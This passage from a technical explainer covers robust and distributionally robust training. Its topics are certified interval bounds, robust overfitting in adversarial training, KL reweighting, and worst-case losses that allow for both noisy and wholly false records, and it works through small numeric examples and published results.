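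The gap between upper and lower estimates can be very wide. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) applies interval training to neural networks built from quantum circuits. It reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the intervals prove that no allowed error changes the model's correct answer. Certified accuracy was 0.99 percentage points below ordinary test accuracy for a small model and 39.71 points below for the worst of the larger models. For that larger model, accuracy under PGD differed from ordinary test accuracy by only 0.14 points, so the true worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere between the certified and PGD accuracies.

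### Certified training in 2026

Certified training minimises an upper estimate, usually together with some other loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best results currently come from methods based on the loose intervals rather than the tightest bounds available. Training on a bound favours weights for which that bound is tight. The resulting networks generally do far worse on clean data than ordinary ones.

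The leading methods therefore combine upper and lower estimates. MTL-IBP minimises α times the interval bound plus (1 − α) times the loss that PGD finds. SABR applies intervals to a smaller box around the point that PGD finds. Neither training loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the inflated loss. With estimates of 5 and 2 in the tiny network, MTL-IBP gives 3.5 at α = 0.5, above the inflated loss of 3, but 2.6 at α = 0.2, below it. The proof comes from a separate verification after training. To get the guarantee on clean loss, a modeller with noisy training data would have to compute the upper estimate for the finished model at every training record.

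Kaulen and colleagues retuned four methods with the same search procedure and compared them over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For small errors (2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on the harder Tiny ImageNet), SABR and MTL-IBP were best, and retuning improved on published results by about one to two percentage points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all the methods did about equally well, including plain interval training, which dates from the late 2010s. They conclude that progress on larger errors has stalled. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test set inflates the results, since every method did worse when they tuned on separate validation data.

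Zhang and colleagues still describe adversarial training as the primary defence. Certified methods have not replaced it, so most models trained on an inflated loss have no proven bound.

### Two approximations that avoid the hard maximum

Sinha and colleagues start from the earlier formula for a shared budget, with a penalty of γ times the squared distance moved. They fix γ in advance instead of searching for the best value, and train on the average penalised maximum.

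This is much easier if the loss is smooth. Suppose that its gradient with respect to the data changes at a rate of at most L. When 2γ is larger than L, the penalty curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards, so the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient search finds it. Training then converges at the same rate as ordinary training with a smooth nonconvex loss. A guarantee also remains, because a move of at most ε costs at most γε²:

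inflated loss ≤ γε² + penalised maximum

However, a γ large enough to remove the false peaks may make the bound useless. In the tiny network, γ = 1 gives a bound of exactly 3 but leaves two peaks, one on each side of zero. With γ = 3, only one peak remains, but the bound rises to 7.3. Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness, and need smooth functions in place of the ReLU. Piat and colleagues say that γ is hard to choose well.

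A gradient penalty avoids the search altogether. If the loss were linear across the ball, the worst error would add ε times the dual norm of its gradient with respect to the data:

inflated loss ≈ loss at the record + ε × (dual norm of the gradient)

This estimate is almost right for squared loss in a linear model. In the earlier regression example, it gives 42 instead of 42.25 because it omits only the squared shift. In the tiny network, it gives 0.5 + 1.5 · 1 = 2, which is too low because the gradient at the record doesn't reflect the steeper slope below zero. The estimate can be too high when the loss flattens out away from the record.

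| Method | Estimate in the tiny network (true value 3) | Can it be too low? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from the record | 2 | Yes |
| Gradient penalty | 2 | Yes |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | No |
| Penalised version, γ = 1 or 3 | 3 or 7.3 | Only if the search misses the highest peak |
| Interval bounds | 5 | No |

Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025), in *DRO-Augment Framework*, justify the gradient penalty with a theorem in which the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of records T grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed radius for measurement error. They also added the penalty to methods that train on varied copies of each image. On MNIST, under PGD errors of up to 8/255, the penalty raised the accuracy of the best of these methods from 72.8% to 80.9%. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% with errors almost ten times as large, though the networks and the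 searches differed.

### When single-step training fails

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the search with a single step of size ε from the record. Like the gradient penalty, it is accurate if the loss is nearly linear across the ball, and Mądry and colleagues found that it often works for small radii. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, it failed completely. Their larger network had these accuracies:

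| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM produces only one altered version of each image. The network can learn to classify that version correctly without lowering the loss elsewhere in the ball. Its worst-case error rate is about 5% when measured with FGSM, but 100% when measured with a seven-step search.

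The FGSM-trained network's accuracy figures are enough to show, without a stronger search, that the single step missed the worst case. The network was right on 95.1% of altered images but only 90.3% of unaltered ones. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on unaltered images, because the unaltered image is itself in the ball. Adding a small random move before the single step doesn't expose the failure, since accuracy was still 95.0%.

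The main test is to run PGD with many steps and several random starts on held-out records, adding steps until the loss stops rising. Another test is to increase the radius. If every pixel can change by more than half the brightness scale, an adversary can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that paper's search must have been too weak.

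### Computing cost

Each PGD step needs a pass forwards and backwards through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Ten steps plus the update should therefore take about 11 times as long as ERM. Bennouna and colleagues measured the time for one epoch (one pass through the training data):

| Network and data | ERM, minutes | PGD training, minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
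| ConvNet, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.28 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.24 | 2.60 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3.39 | 6.06 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNet, Tiny ImageNet | 7.65 | 39.59 | 5.2 |

Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs takes 48 minutes with ERM and almost nine hours with PGD. Sinha and colleagues report that their penalised version takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

Interval bounds take little computation, because each layer needs only one calculation for the centres and another for the radii. The slow part of certified training is checking the finished network with an exact verifier, which splits the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison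 between methods unchanged. They recommend developing networks that are faster to verify instead of spending more time on proofs for a few additional images.

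## Overfitting that remains because the sample is finite

Even when we can compute the inflated loss exactly, training minimises its average over T records, and a model may fit those records by luck. In the earlier example with the records 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the chosen model had an average inflated loss of 0.83 on the sample, but its average on new records from the same instrument would be 1. Noise cannot explain this gap, because both figures already assume the worst errors.

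A flexible model can produce a much larger gap between its error on training records and on new ones. Suppose a coin toss decides each record's label, and all the training records lie more than 2ε apart. A large enough network can assign each training record's label to the entire ball of radius ε around it, so no allowed error makes the network wrong on the training data. On new records, no model has an expected accuracy above 50%. Inflation makes the network fit balls instead of points, but the balls are still centred on the training records.

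Worst-case training is ERM with the inflated loss, so the proof that ERM overfits, which compares models trained on two independent data sets, still applies. Averaged over data sets, the trained model's inflated loss on its training data therefore cannot exceed its inflated loss on new data. The proof doesn't give the size of the gap.

### Robust overfitting in neural networks

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can because the test loss tends to keep falling even after the network fits its training data perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Throughout training they tracked the robust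 error, the share of images the network gets wrong under a ten-step search with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

Shortly after the first cut, the robust error on test images fell to 43.2%. Further training continued to lower the robust loss on the training images, but the robust test error rose and ended at 51.4%. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried:

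| Data | Limit on the errors | Best robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In this kind of overfitting, the search still finds the harmful errors, and the network has learned to resist them on the training images. This differs from the failure of single-step training, where the search misses those errors.

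Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't remove the overfitting, and their best epochs were worse. Larger networks had lower robust test error, but they still got worse towards the end of training.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest error on held-out data. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and trained a smaller network, a variant of ResNet-18. Early stopping gave a robust test error of 46.9%, 0.2 percentage points above the lowest error at any epoch on the test set. Without early stopping, the same kind of network ended at 53.0% with an ℓ₁ penalty on the weights and 55.2% with a squared ℓ₂ penalty. Masking a random patch of each image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%.

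Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 added images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best epoch had a robust test error of 40.2%. But the error varied widely from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1% at the end of training. The benefit of extra images is consistent with the gap being mostly statistical error.

The finding also changed how to read earlier comparisons. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary and robust errors, had reported a robust error of 43.4%, which people took as a clear advance over PGD training. Most of that apparent advance came from stopping training early. With the same network and search, plain PGD training reached 42.3% at its best epoch, and TRADES deteriorated to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end.

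### Splitting the gap in two

Bennouna and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Let A and B be two independent data sets of the same size, and let θ_A and θ_B be the models that worst-case training produces from them. B(θ) is the data set B after every record has moved to its worst candidate for θ, and L(θ, D) is the average ordinary loss of θ on a data set D. The average inflated loss of θ on B is L(θ, B(θ)).

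The model θ_A has never seen B, so L(θ_A, B(θ_A)) measures its inflated loss on new data. Because A and B have the same distribution, we can use θ_B and its own data for the training loss:

expected gap = E[L(θ_A, B(θ_A))] − E[L(θ_B, B(θ_B))]

Now add and subtract L(θ_A, B(θ_B)), the loss of the first model under errors chosen to hurt the second:

expected gap = E[L(θ_A, B(θ_B)) − L(θ_B, B(θ_B))] + E[L(θ_A, B(θ_A)) − L(θ_A, B(θ_B))]

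The last bracket is the effect of changing the adversary. It compares one model on the same records under two sets of errors, and it cannot be negative because B(θ_A) contains the worst errors for θ_A. The other bracket compares two models on one altered data set. It equals the ordinary ERM gap on altered data if ERM would also pick θ_B from B(θ_B) and θ_A from A(θ_A).

That condition follows from assuming a saddle point, where the errors are the worst possible for the trained model and the trained model has the lowest ordinary loss when those errors are held fixed.

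In a small example, each data set has one record, equal to 0 or 2 with equal probability. The noise radius is 1 and the loss is squared. Training makes θ equal to the record, which gives an inflated loss of 1. A new record has the same value half the time, and its inflated loss is then also 1. Otherwise it is 2 away from θ, and its inflated loss is 3² = 9. The average inflated loss on new data is therefore 5, which is 4 more than the training loss.

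To split this gap, suppose the model is θ = 0 and the new record is 2. The worst error moves the record to 3, for a loss of 9. For a model trained on the new record, θ = 2, an error in either direction is equally bad. At a saddle point, the adversary must choose each direction half the time, because if it always moved the record to 3, θ = 3 would be a better choice than θ = 2. On the values 1 and 3, θ = 0 has an average loss of 5 and θ = 2 has a loss of 1. The change of adversary therefore adds 9 − 5 = 4, and the ERM gap is 5 − 1 = 4. The two records differ only half the time, so each part contributes 2 on average.

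| Loss | Gap of ordinary training | ERM gap on altered data | Change of adversary | Gap of worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Absolute | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Bennouna and colleagues conclude that adversarial training overfits more than ERM. That holds here for squared loss, but for absolute loss the two gaps are equal. The theorem compares worst-case training with ERM on altered data, and ERM can have a smaller gap on altered data than on the original records. Worst-case training can also overfit less than ERM. In linear regression, a large enough radius sets all the weights to zero whatever the sample, so the model cannot overfit.

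The saddle-point assumption holds for convex losses such as logistic regression. Neural networks need not satisfy it, although Bennouna and colleagues cite work suggesting that they may do so approximately. Without it, the total gap and the effect of changing the adversary are still nonnegative, but the other bracketed term is no longer an ERM gap and could be negative. The theorem also applies to models that minimise the training loss exactly, so it doesn't explain why the test error starts to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

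### Reweighting the inflated losses

A noise ball gives little protection when a sample contains some kinds of record too often and others too rarely. Bennouna and colleagues therefore change the records' weights as well as their positions. They first move each record to its worst candidate, which gives the inflated losses. An adversary then raises the weights of records with high losses and lowers the weights of the others.

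The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence limits how far the weights can change. If each of the T records starts with weight 1/T and ends with weight qᵢ, then

KL = (1/T) · [ln(1/(Tq₁)) + … + ln(1/(Tq_T))]

This is zero when the weights don't change and grows without limit as any record's weight approaches zero. The new estimate is the highest weighted average with a divergence of at most r:

estimate = maximum of q₁ℓᴺ(θ, z₁) + … + q_Tℓᴺ(θ, z_T) + q₀ · (largest possible loss)

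All the weights, including q₀, add up to 1. The extra weight q₀ allows for data unlike anything in the sample.

With two records whose inflated losses are 1 and 3, where 3 is also the largest possible loss, q₀ is zero because it is cheaper to put the weight on the second record. If that record has weight q, the limit on the divergence becomes

−½ · ln(4q(1 − q)) ≤ r

For r = 0.1, the largest allowed q is about 0.71, which leaves 0.29 for the first record. The estimate rises from 2 to 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 3, or about 2.43.

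KL divergence suits sampling error because it measures how unlikely a sample would be. If high-loss records really made up 71% of the data, the probability that a sample of 100 contained 50 or fewer of them would be at most e^(−0.1 × 100), about 1 in 22,000. The general bound is e^(−rT), where T is the sample size, so a larger sample allows a smaller r. With 10,000 records, r = 0.001 gives the same bound and adds only 0.045 to the estimate instead of 0.43. Using a hundred times as much data reduces the addition about tenfold, as it does the statistical error, but leaves the noise radius ε unchanged.

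Reweighting alone cannot replace the noise set. If every record is slightly wrong, the true distribution may give zero probability to the exact values in the sample, which makes the KL divergence infinite however small the errors are. Bennouna and Van Parys warn that an estimate based only on KL divergence, which works well for exact data, can then be far below the clean loss.

The extra weight q₀ matters when much larger losses are possible. The estimate in the example would be 2.82 if the largest possible loss were 10 instead of 3, and 11.3 if the largest possible loss were 100. A rare kind of data might be missing from the sample, and we cannot tell from the sample how badly the model would do on that data.

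Computing the largest possible loss of a network is impractical, so Bennouna and colleagues replace it with the largest loss that PGD finds in the current minibatch, the small group of records used for one weight update. They also calculate the weights separately for each minibatch. Both shortcuts lower the estimate. Suppose one minibatch contains two records with an inflated loss of 1, and another contains two with an inflated loss of 3. Reweighting within each minibatch changes nothing, so the average stays at 2, although reweighting all four records together would give 2.43. If a network fits every training record perfectly, the estimate is zero, whereas the exact formula would give 9.5% of the largest possible loss at r = 0.1.

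The extra computation is small for large networks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an epoch took about 6% longer than with plain PGD training. For a small network on MNIST, it took more than four times as long, because finding the weights takes about the same time regardless of network size.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Bennouna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same kind of ResNet-18. At the last epoch, robust test error was 53.9% with plain adversarial training, 52.0% with TRADES, and 49.6% with reweighting. The difference between the best and last epochs shrank from about 7 percentage points to 1.8.

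Reweighting improved the test loss more clearly than the error rate. Under plain training, the test loss rose sharply in the late stages because the network grew more confident in its mistakes, while with reweighting it kept falling. In a separate experiment without adversarial noise, networks were trained on random samples of 5% to 50% of CIFAR-10. Reweighting lowered the test loss, most for the smallest samples, and made it vary less between samples.

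Early stopping still did better, with a robust error of 46.9%. Reweighting also had a higher robust error at its best epoch (47.8%) than plain training did (46.8%). Bennouna and colleagues respond that the error changes steeply around the best epoch, so early stopping could be unreliable on smaller data sets. That is plausible, but on CIFAR-10, 1,000 held-out images were enough for early stopping to work.

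Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, retrained the method and compared it with their own. Their method also reweights the records within a KL ball, but it limits how far the data move on average instead of how far each record moves. The table gives robust test errors at the last epoch, with those at the best epoch in brackets.

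| Method | CIFAR-10, Bennouna and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 53.9% (46.8%) | 54.8% (47.1%) | 78.1% (70.6%) |
| KL reweighting | 49.6% (47.8%) | 52.7% (48.8%) | 78.9% (71.7%) |
| Average movement and KL | not tested | 51.4% (48.1%) | 76.9% (71.1%) |

The gain from KL reweighting at the last epoch was about half as large in the second CIFAR-10 experiment, and it disappeared on CIFAR-100. It also disappeared on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, where plain training ended with 51.2% error and reweighting with 51.6%. The method of Liu and colleagues ended with 48.7% error on that network, which is still higher than the 44.4% from the best epoch of plain training.

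The measured gain depends partly on the search used to measure it. Under PGD with 200 steps, KL reweighting raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 percentage points over plain training. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four searches, the gain was only 0.4 points. The method of Liu and colleagues gained 3.9 points under PGD and 2.4 under AutoAttack. Stronger reweighting also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which in their experiments fell from 84.8% without reweighting to 80.4% with a KL radius of 0.2.

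These results favour early stopping if the modeller has enough data to set some aside. Reweighting is more attractive if there is no good way to choose the stopping point, or if the size of the loss matters as well as the error rate.

### Testing the guarantee

Bennouna and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their estimate is an upper bound on the loss for all models at once. Their finite-sample theorem requires a safety margin δ. The noise set must extend at least δ beyond the actual errors, and the modeller must also allow for a fraction of wholly false records that exceeds the true fraction by at least δ. The probability that the bound fails for any model is then at most

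(4/δ)ᵐ · e^(−rT)

Here m is the covering number, the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the set of all possible data points. The number of weights in the model does not appear in the formula, which is unusual and attractive for networks that have more weights than training records. They also prove that if another estimate is lower for even one model and one data set, then in some situation its probability of failure shrinks more slowly than e^(−rT).

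The covering number grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, we measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm, and δ = 0.1. Each input then needs 5 intervals, and d inputs need 5ᵈ balls. With r = 0.1 and ignoring labels, a 95% guarantee requires:

| Number of inputs | Balls | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 215 |
| 2 | 25 | 953 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 360 million |
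| 784 (a small grey image) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | more than 10⁵⁴⁹ |

The guarantee is usable for two inputs but not for images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with these settings about 1,350 balls would have to cover all colour images. A larger δ reduces the number of balls but also raises the estimate. Even δ = 0.1 requires the modeller to protect against 10% of records being false when there may be no false records. The CIFAR-10 experiment made no allowance for false records, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

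Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form. They don't need a separate allowance for false records, because a limit on average movement already lets a few records move a long way. In reply to the objection about covering numbers, they point out that real images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, citing estimates of about 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10. This greatly reduces the number of images required, but with 5 intervals in each of 26 dimensions, the calculation above still requires over 5 × 10¹⁹. Their theorem needs more balls because it uses a δ below 0.1 at the radii they tested.

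A held-out sample gives a more useful check. The finished model hasn't seen those records, so their average inflated loss is an unbiased estimate of its inflated loss on new records, whatever the dimension. With 1,000 held-out images and a robust error near 47%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. (Choosing among many epochs on the same images makes the estimate slightly optimistic, and a PGD search can still miss the worst errors.)

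### When reweighting doesn't change the classifier

Reweighting can raise the estimate without changing which classifier looks best. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) studies reweighting limited by any divergence from a broad family that includes KL. It first considers the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The adversary can raise this loss only by moving weight from correct records to mistaken ones, so the worst case depends only on the share of mistakes. With r = 0.1, an error rate of 10% becomes 28%, and 20% becomes 41%. The classifier with fewer mistakes still has the lower estimate, unless both estimates have reached 100%.

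The same reasoning applies to robust error, because each record is either safe against every allowed error or not. Ranking finished networks by reweighted robust error would give the same order as ranking them by plain robust error.

Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as logistic loss or cross-entropy. For a wide class of these losses, Hu and colleagues prove that reweighting still leads to the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution, which ERM also finds. This result requires complete knowledge of the distribution and a model flexible enough to represent any function. With a limited model and a finite sample, they prove only that, for losses that depend on a single output, any solution of reweighted training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. The reweighted classifier can then differ from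 the one ordinary ERM finds, but it may be more sensitive to outliers.

In their tests with linear models, KL reweighting gave a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight data sets, with differences ranging from 15.4% against 15.3% to 30.8% against 25.2%. They used a large, fixed radius of 0.5 because they wanted to protect against a real change in the distribution. A radius meant for sampling error should shrink as the data grow, so these tests probably overstate the harm of using KL reweighting to guard against sampling error.

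In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, and a steeper loss can protect against distribution shift. Outliers are still a danger because the adversary gives them the most weight.

### Intersecting two Wasserstein balls

For logistic regression, an ordinary Wasserstein ball can take the place of the KL ball. Selvi, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, begin with the inflated logistic loss and take its worst average over all distributions within a 1-Wasserstein distance ρ of the sample. If labels cannot change, this adds the same norm penalty as it does for the ordinary logistic loss:

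average inflated logistic loss + ρ × (dual norm of θ)

The inflated loss accounts for the noise, and a norm penalty is added to it to account for the finite sample. In the earlier example with a margin of 1 and weights of ℓ₂ norm 5, the inflated loss under ℓ₂ noise was 0.47, and a penalty with ρ = 0.02 adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Selvi and colleagues also allow labels to change, with a penalty for each change, and the problem remains convex.

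A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution may make the estimate very pessimistic. To reduce this pessimism, Selvi and colleagues use a second data set from a related source, such as another region, another period or a generative model. They draw a ball around each data set and consider only the distributions that lie in both. Suppose the highest average loss is 13 in the first ball and 11 in the second. A distribution in both balls can't have an average loss above 11, so the second data set lowers the bound by at least 2.

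The second radius has to cover the difference between the two sources as well as the sampling error in the second data set. If the modeller underestimates that difference, the intersection may exclude the true distribution, which would invalidate the bound. Solving the problem exactly over the intersection is also NP-hard, so Selvi and colleagues solve an approximation. They report that it did better than the methods they compared it with, whether or not the test data contained adversarial errors.

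## Adding protection against wholly false data points

All the guarantees so far require every record to be close to its true value, and a single typing error can break this condition. Suppose a warehouse sends 100 parcels that each weigh 1 kg and cost 12 to post. The scale is accurate to 0.1 kg, but someone enters one weight in grams, as 1,000. A noise radius of 0.1 covers the other 99 errors but not this one, so the average inflated loss may fall below the clean loss.

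The modeller would need a radius of 999 kg to cover the false record. Every record has the same limit, so all 100 parcels could then weigh up to 1,000 kg. The threshold given earlier for linear regression works out to 10.99 kg here. At any larger radius, worst-case training with squared loss ignores the parcel weights and sets the price per kilogram to zero.

A limit on the average error doesn't help much. The false record adds about 10 kg to the average error, so a limit loose enough to allow it would also allow an error of about 10 kg on every parcel, even though the scale is accurate to 0.1 kg. The modeller needs one limit on how far an ordinary record may be wrong and another on how many records may be false.

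### A set with two limits

Bennouna and Van Parys combine the two limits in one ambiguity set. A distribution belongs to the set if some coupling pairs it with the observed distribution so that

probability that (observed value − clean value) lies outside N is at most α

At least a share 1 − α of the probability therefore moves only by errors in the noise set N, and the rest may move anywhere in the range of possible data. For the parcels, N is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 kg and α is 1%. These conditions do not restrict which records are false or how they became so. The false records may depend on the true values, on the noise and on each other.

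If α is zero, the set is the ∞-Wasserstein ball used for noise alone. If N contains only zero, it is a total variation ball, which allows some records to be false but requires the others to be exact. The set is named after the Lévy–Prokhorov metric, an older distance between distributions that uses a single number to limit both the size of the noise and the share of false records. Separate numbers are easier to interpret because the value of an error depends on its unit (0.1 kg is 100 g), while a share has no unit.

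### Deriving the worst case

Fix a model θ, and let M be its largest possible loss on any data point. If a record is merely noisy, the worst clean point behind it gives the inflated loss. If the record is false, the clean point could be anything, and the worst case is M. Treating a record as false therefore raises its loss from the inflated loss to M. This increase is greatest for the record with the lowest inflated loss, so the worst case replaces the lowest α share of the inflated losses and keeps the others:

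worst case = (1 − α) × (average of the highest 1 − α share of inflated losses) + α × M

No distribution in the set gives a higher value. The loss can exceed a record's inflated loss only if probability moves outside N, and only a share α of the probability may move there.

Suppose five records have inflated losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with α = 0.2 and M = 20. Their average is 4. The worst case replaces the 1 with 20, which gives

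(2 + 3 + 4 + 10 + 20) / 5 = 7.8

In finance, the average of the highest losses is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall. Banks usually apply it to a small share of very bad outcomes, but here it covers the highest 80% of losses, which average 4.75. The result is again 0.8 × 4.75 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.8.

If α is 0.1, the formula replaces half the weight of the lowest record, and the result is 5.9. Replacing half a record makes sense for a distribution, but in a data set of five records, if fewer than 10% are false, then none are. The formula gives the worst case over actual data sets when α times the number of records is a whole number.

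The modeller wants an upper bound on the loss, so the records to suspect are those that the model fits best. False records lower the estimate most when they are easy records that have replaced hard ones. As with noise alone, no smaller bound is valid in every case.

The formula can also change which model is best. Suppose a second model has inflated losses of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4.5, and M is 20 for both models. Its average is higher than that of the model above, 4.1 against 4, but its worst case is lower, at 7.3. Replacing its easiest record with a false one raises its average less, because it has no very easy records.

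Once the modeller has the inflated losses and M, they only need to sort the losses and add them up. If the ordinary loss is convex in θ, the new estimate is too, for the same reason that the inflated loss is.

### The largest possible loss

In the example, the worst case is 3.8 + 0.2M, which is 5.8 for M = 10, 23.8 for M = 100, and 203.8 for M = 1,000. The five records are the same each time, and in the last case they account for less than 2% of the estimate.

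Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) point out in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that the estimate is infinite for any α above zero if the loss has no upper limit, as with squared loss on unrestricted data. The modeller must therefore state a range for the data, which the formulas for noise alone did not require. For parcels, the range might come from the carrier's maximum weight. A stated range also exposes some false records directly. If the carrier accepts nothing above 30 kg, the entry of 1,000 must be wrong.

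M usually differs between models. In linear regression over a wide range of inputs, it tends to grow with the weights, so α × M works like another penalty on large weights.

For the zero–one loss, M is 1 for any classifier that can be wrong somewhere. The formula counts an additional share α of all records as mistakes, so a robust error of 10% becomes 15% when α is 5%. Every classifier's error rises by the same amount until it reaches 100%, so the ranking of trained classifiers does not change, as with reweighting.

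The minibatch shortcut that Bennouna and colleagues use for neural networks can lower this estimate too. If the five records above formed a minibatch, M would be 10 and the estimate would be 5.8 instead of 7.8.

### Why robust statistics does the opposite

Robust statistics is an older field that studies how to limit the influence of outliers. Least trimmed squares, one of its standard methods, fits a linear model after discarding a fixed number of records with the largest residuals. For the losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, a trimming method would drop the 10, while the worst-case formula drops the 1.

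*The Trimmed Lasso* (Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder, 2017) contrasts least trimmed squares, a "min-min" problem, with robust optimisation, a "min-max" problem. Least trimmed squares minimises over both the model and the choice of records to discard, which amounts to an optimistic assumption about which records are false. Robust optimisation minimises over the model but maximises over the errors. The min-min problem is usually harder to solve, because a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. There are about 17 trillion ways to discard 10 records out of 100, although specialised algorithms avoid trying them all.

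For example, suppose the possible values run from 0 to 10 and the records are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. There is no noise, but one record may be false. The model is a single number θ, fitted with squared loss. Trimming removes the 10 and gives θ = 0. ERM gives the mean, θ = 2. The worst-case formula replaces one of the zeros with another 10 and gives θ = 4.

| Method | θ | Clean loss if the 10 should be 0 | Clean loss if one 0 should be 10 |
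|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| ERM | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Worst-case formula | 4 | 16 | 24 |

Trimming is perfect if the 10 is false but the worst of the three methods if one of the zeros is false. The worst-case formula has the smallest maximum loss, 24, but does worst when the 10 is false. The five records are the same in both cases, so no method can determine from them alone which case holds.

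The choice therefore depends on what the modeller knows about clean data. If a room temperature is recorded as 2,000 degrees, the modeller knows it is wrong and should remove it. But a few very large insurance claims are normal and may make up much of the total cost, so an insurer that trimmed them would set its premiums too low. The insurer also has reason to fear that a large claim is missing from the data, and the worst-case formula guards against this.

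Chan and colleagues argue that when the clean distribution can be anything, an outlier added by an adversary cannot be distinguished from a genuine rare value. The modeller can remove outliers only by assuming that clean data do not naturally produce them, for instance because the data are normally distributed.

Such an assumption also changes the worst case. Suppose clean values are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and an adversary may have replaced up to 5% of a very large sample. If the records look exactly like a normal distribution with mean 0, the true mean must be within about 0.125 of zero, because two such distributions with means further apart differ by more than 5% in total variation. Without the assumption, the replaced values could have been anywhere in the range the data allows, so the true mean could be far from zero.

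Chan and colleagues study this restricted set for a family that includes the normal distribution with known spread. They prove that the set is never wider than a confidence interval based on the robust estimator Peter Huber proposed in 1964, and that it is narrower for some data. So worst-case reasoning does not by itself require giving outliers more weight. In this setting, the extra weight comes from allowing every possible clean distribution.

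They are more critical of an optimistic formula that Jiang and Xie proposed in 2021, which minimises over both the model and the distributions in the ambiguity set. The formula reproduces several classical methods for handling outliers, but the case for it rests on that resemblance, since a best-case estimate does not itself guarantee any protection.

### Wasserstein methods that allow outliers

Later work seeks a compromise that allows some false records and assumes only that the clean data are not too widely spread. It starts from a distance that Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021) proposed in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is very sensitive to a few distant points, like the parcel of 1,000 kg. Their distance first removes a fixed share of outliers from the contaminated distributions, then measures how far the remaining probability has to move.

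Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, build an ambiguity set from this distance. It contains the distributions whose spread around a central point z₀ is at most σ and which are within a distance ρ of the records after leaving out a share α. The distance ρ limits average movement (or root-mean-square movement, at order 2), so small errors share a budget, unlike in the Lévy–Prokhorov set. To find z₀, the method trims extreme values from each coordinate and averages the rest.

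The resulting formula also uses CVaR and discards the lowest α share, but it applies CVaR to a penalised loss, which subtracts one penalty for distance from z₀ and another for moving away from the record. A distant outlier incurs the first penalty if it stays where it is and the second if it moves closer to z₀. Its penalised loss can therefore be very low, in which case the formula discards it.

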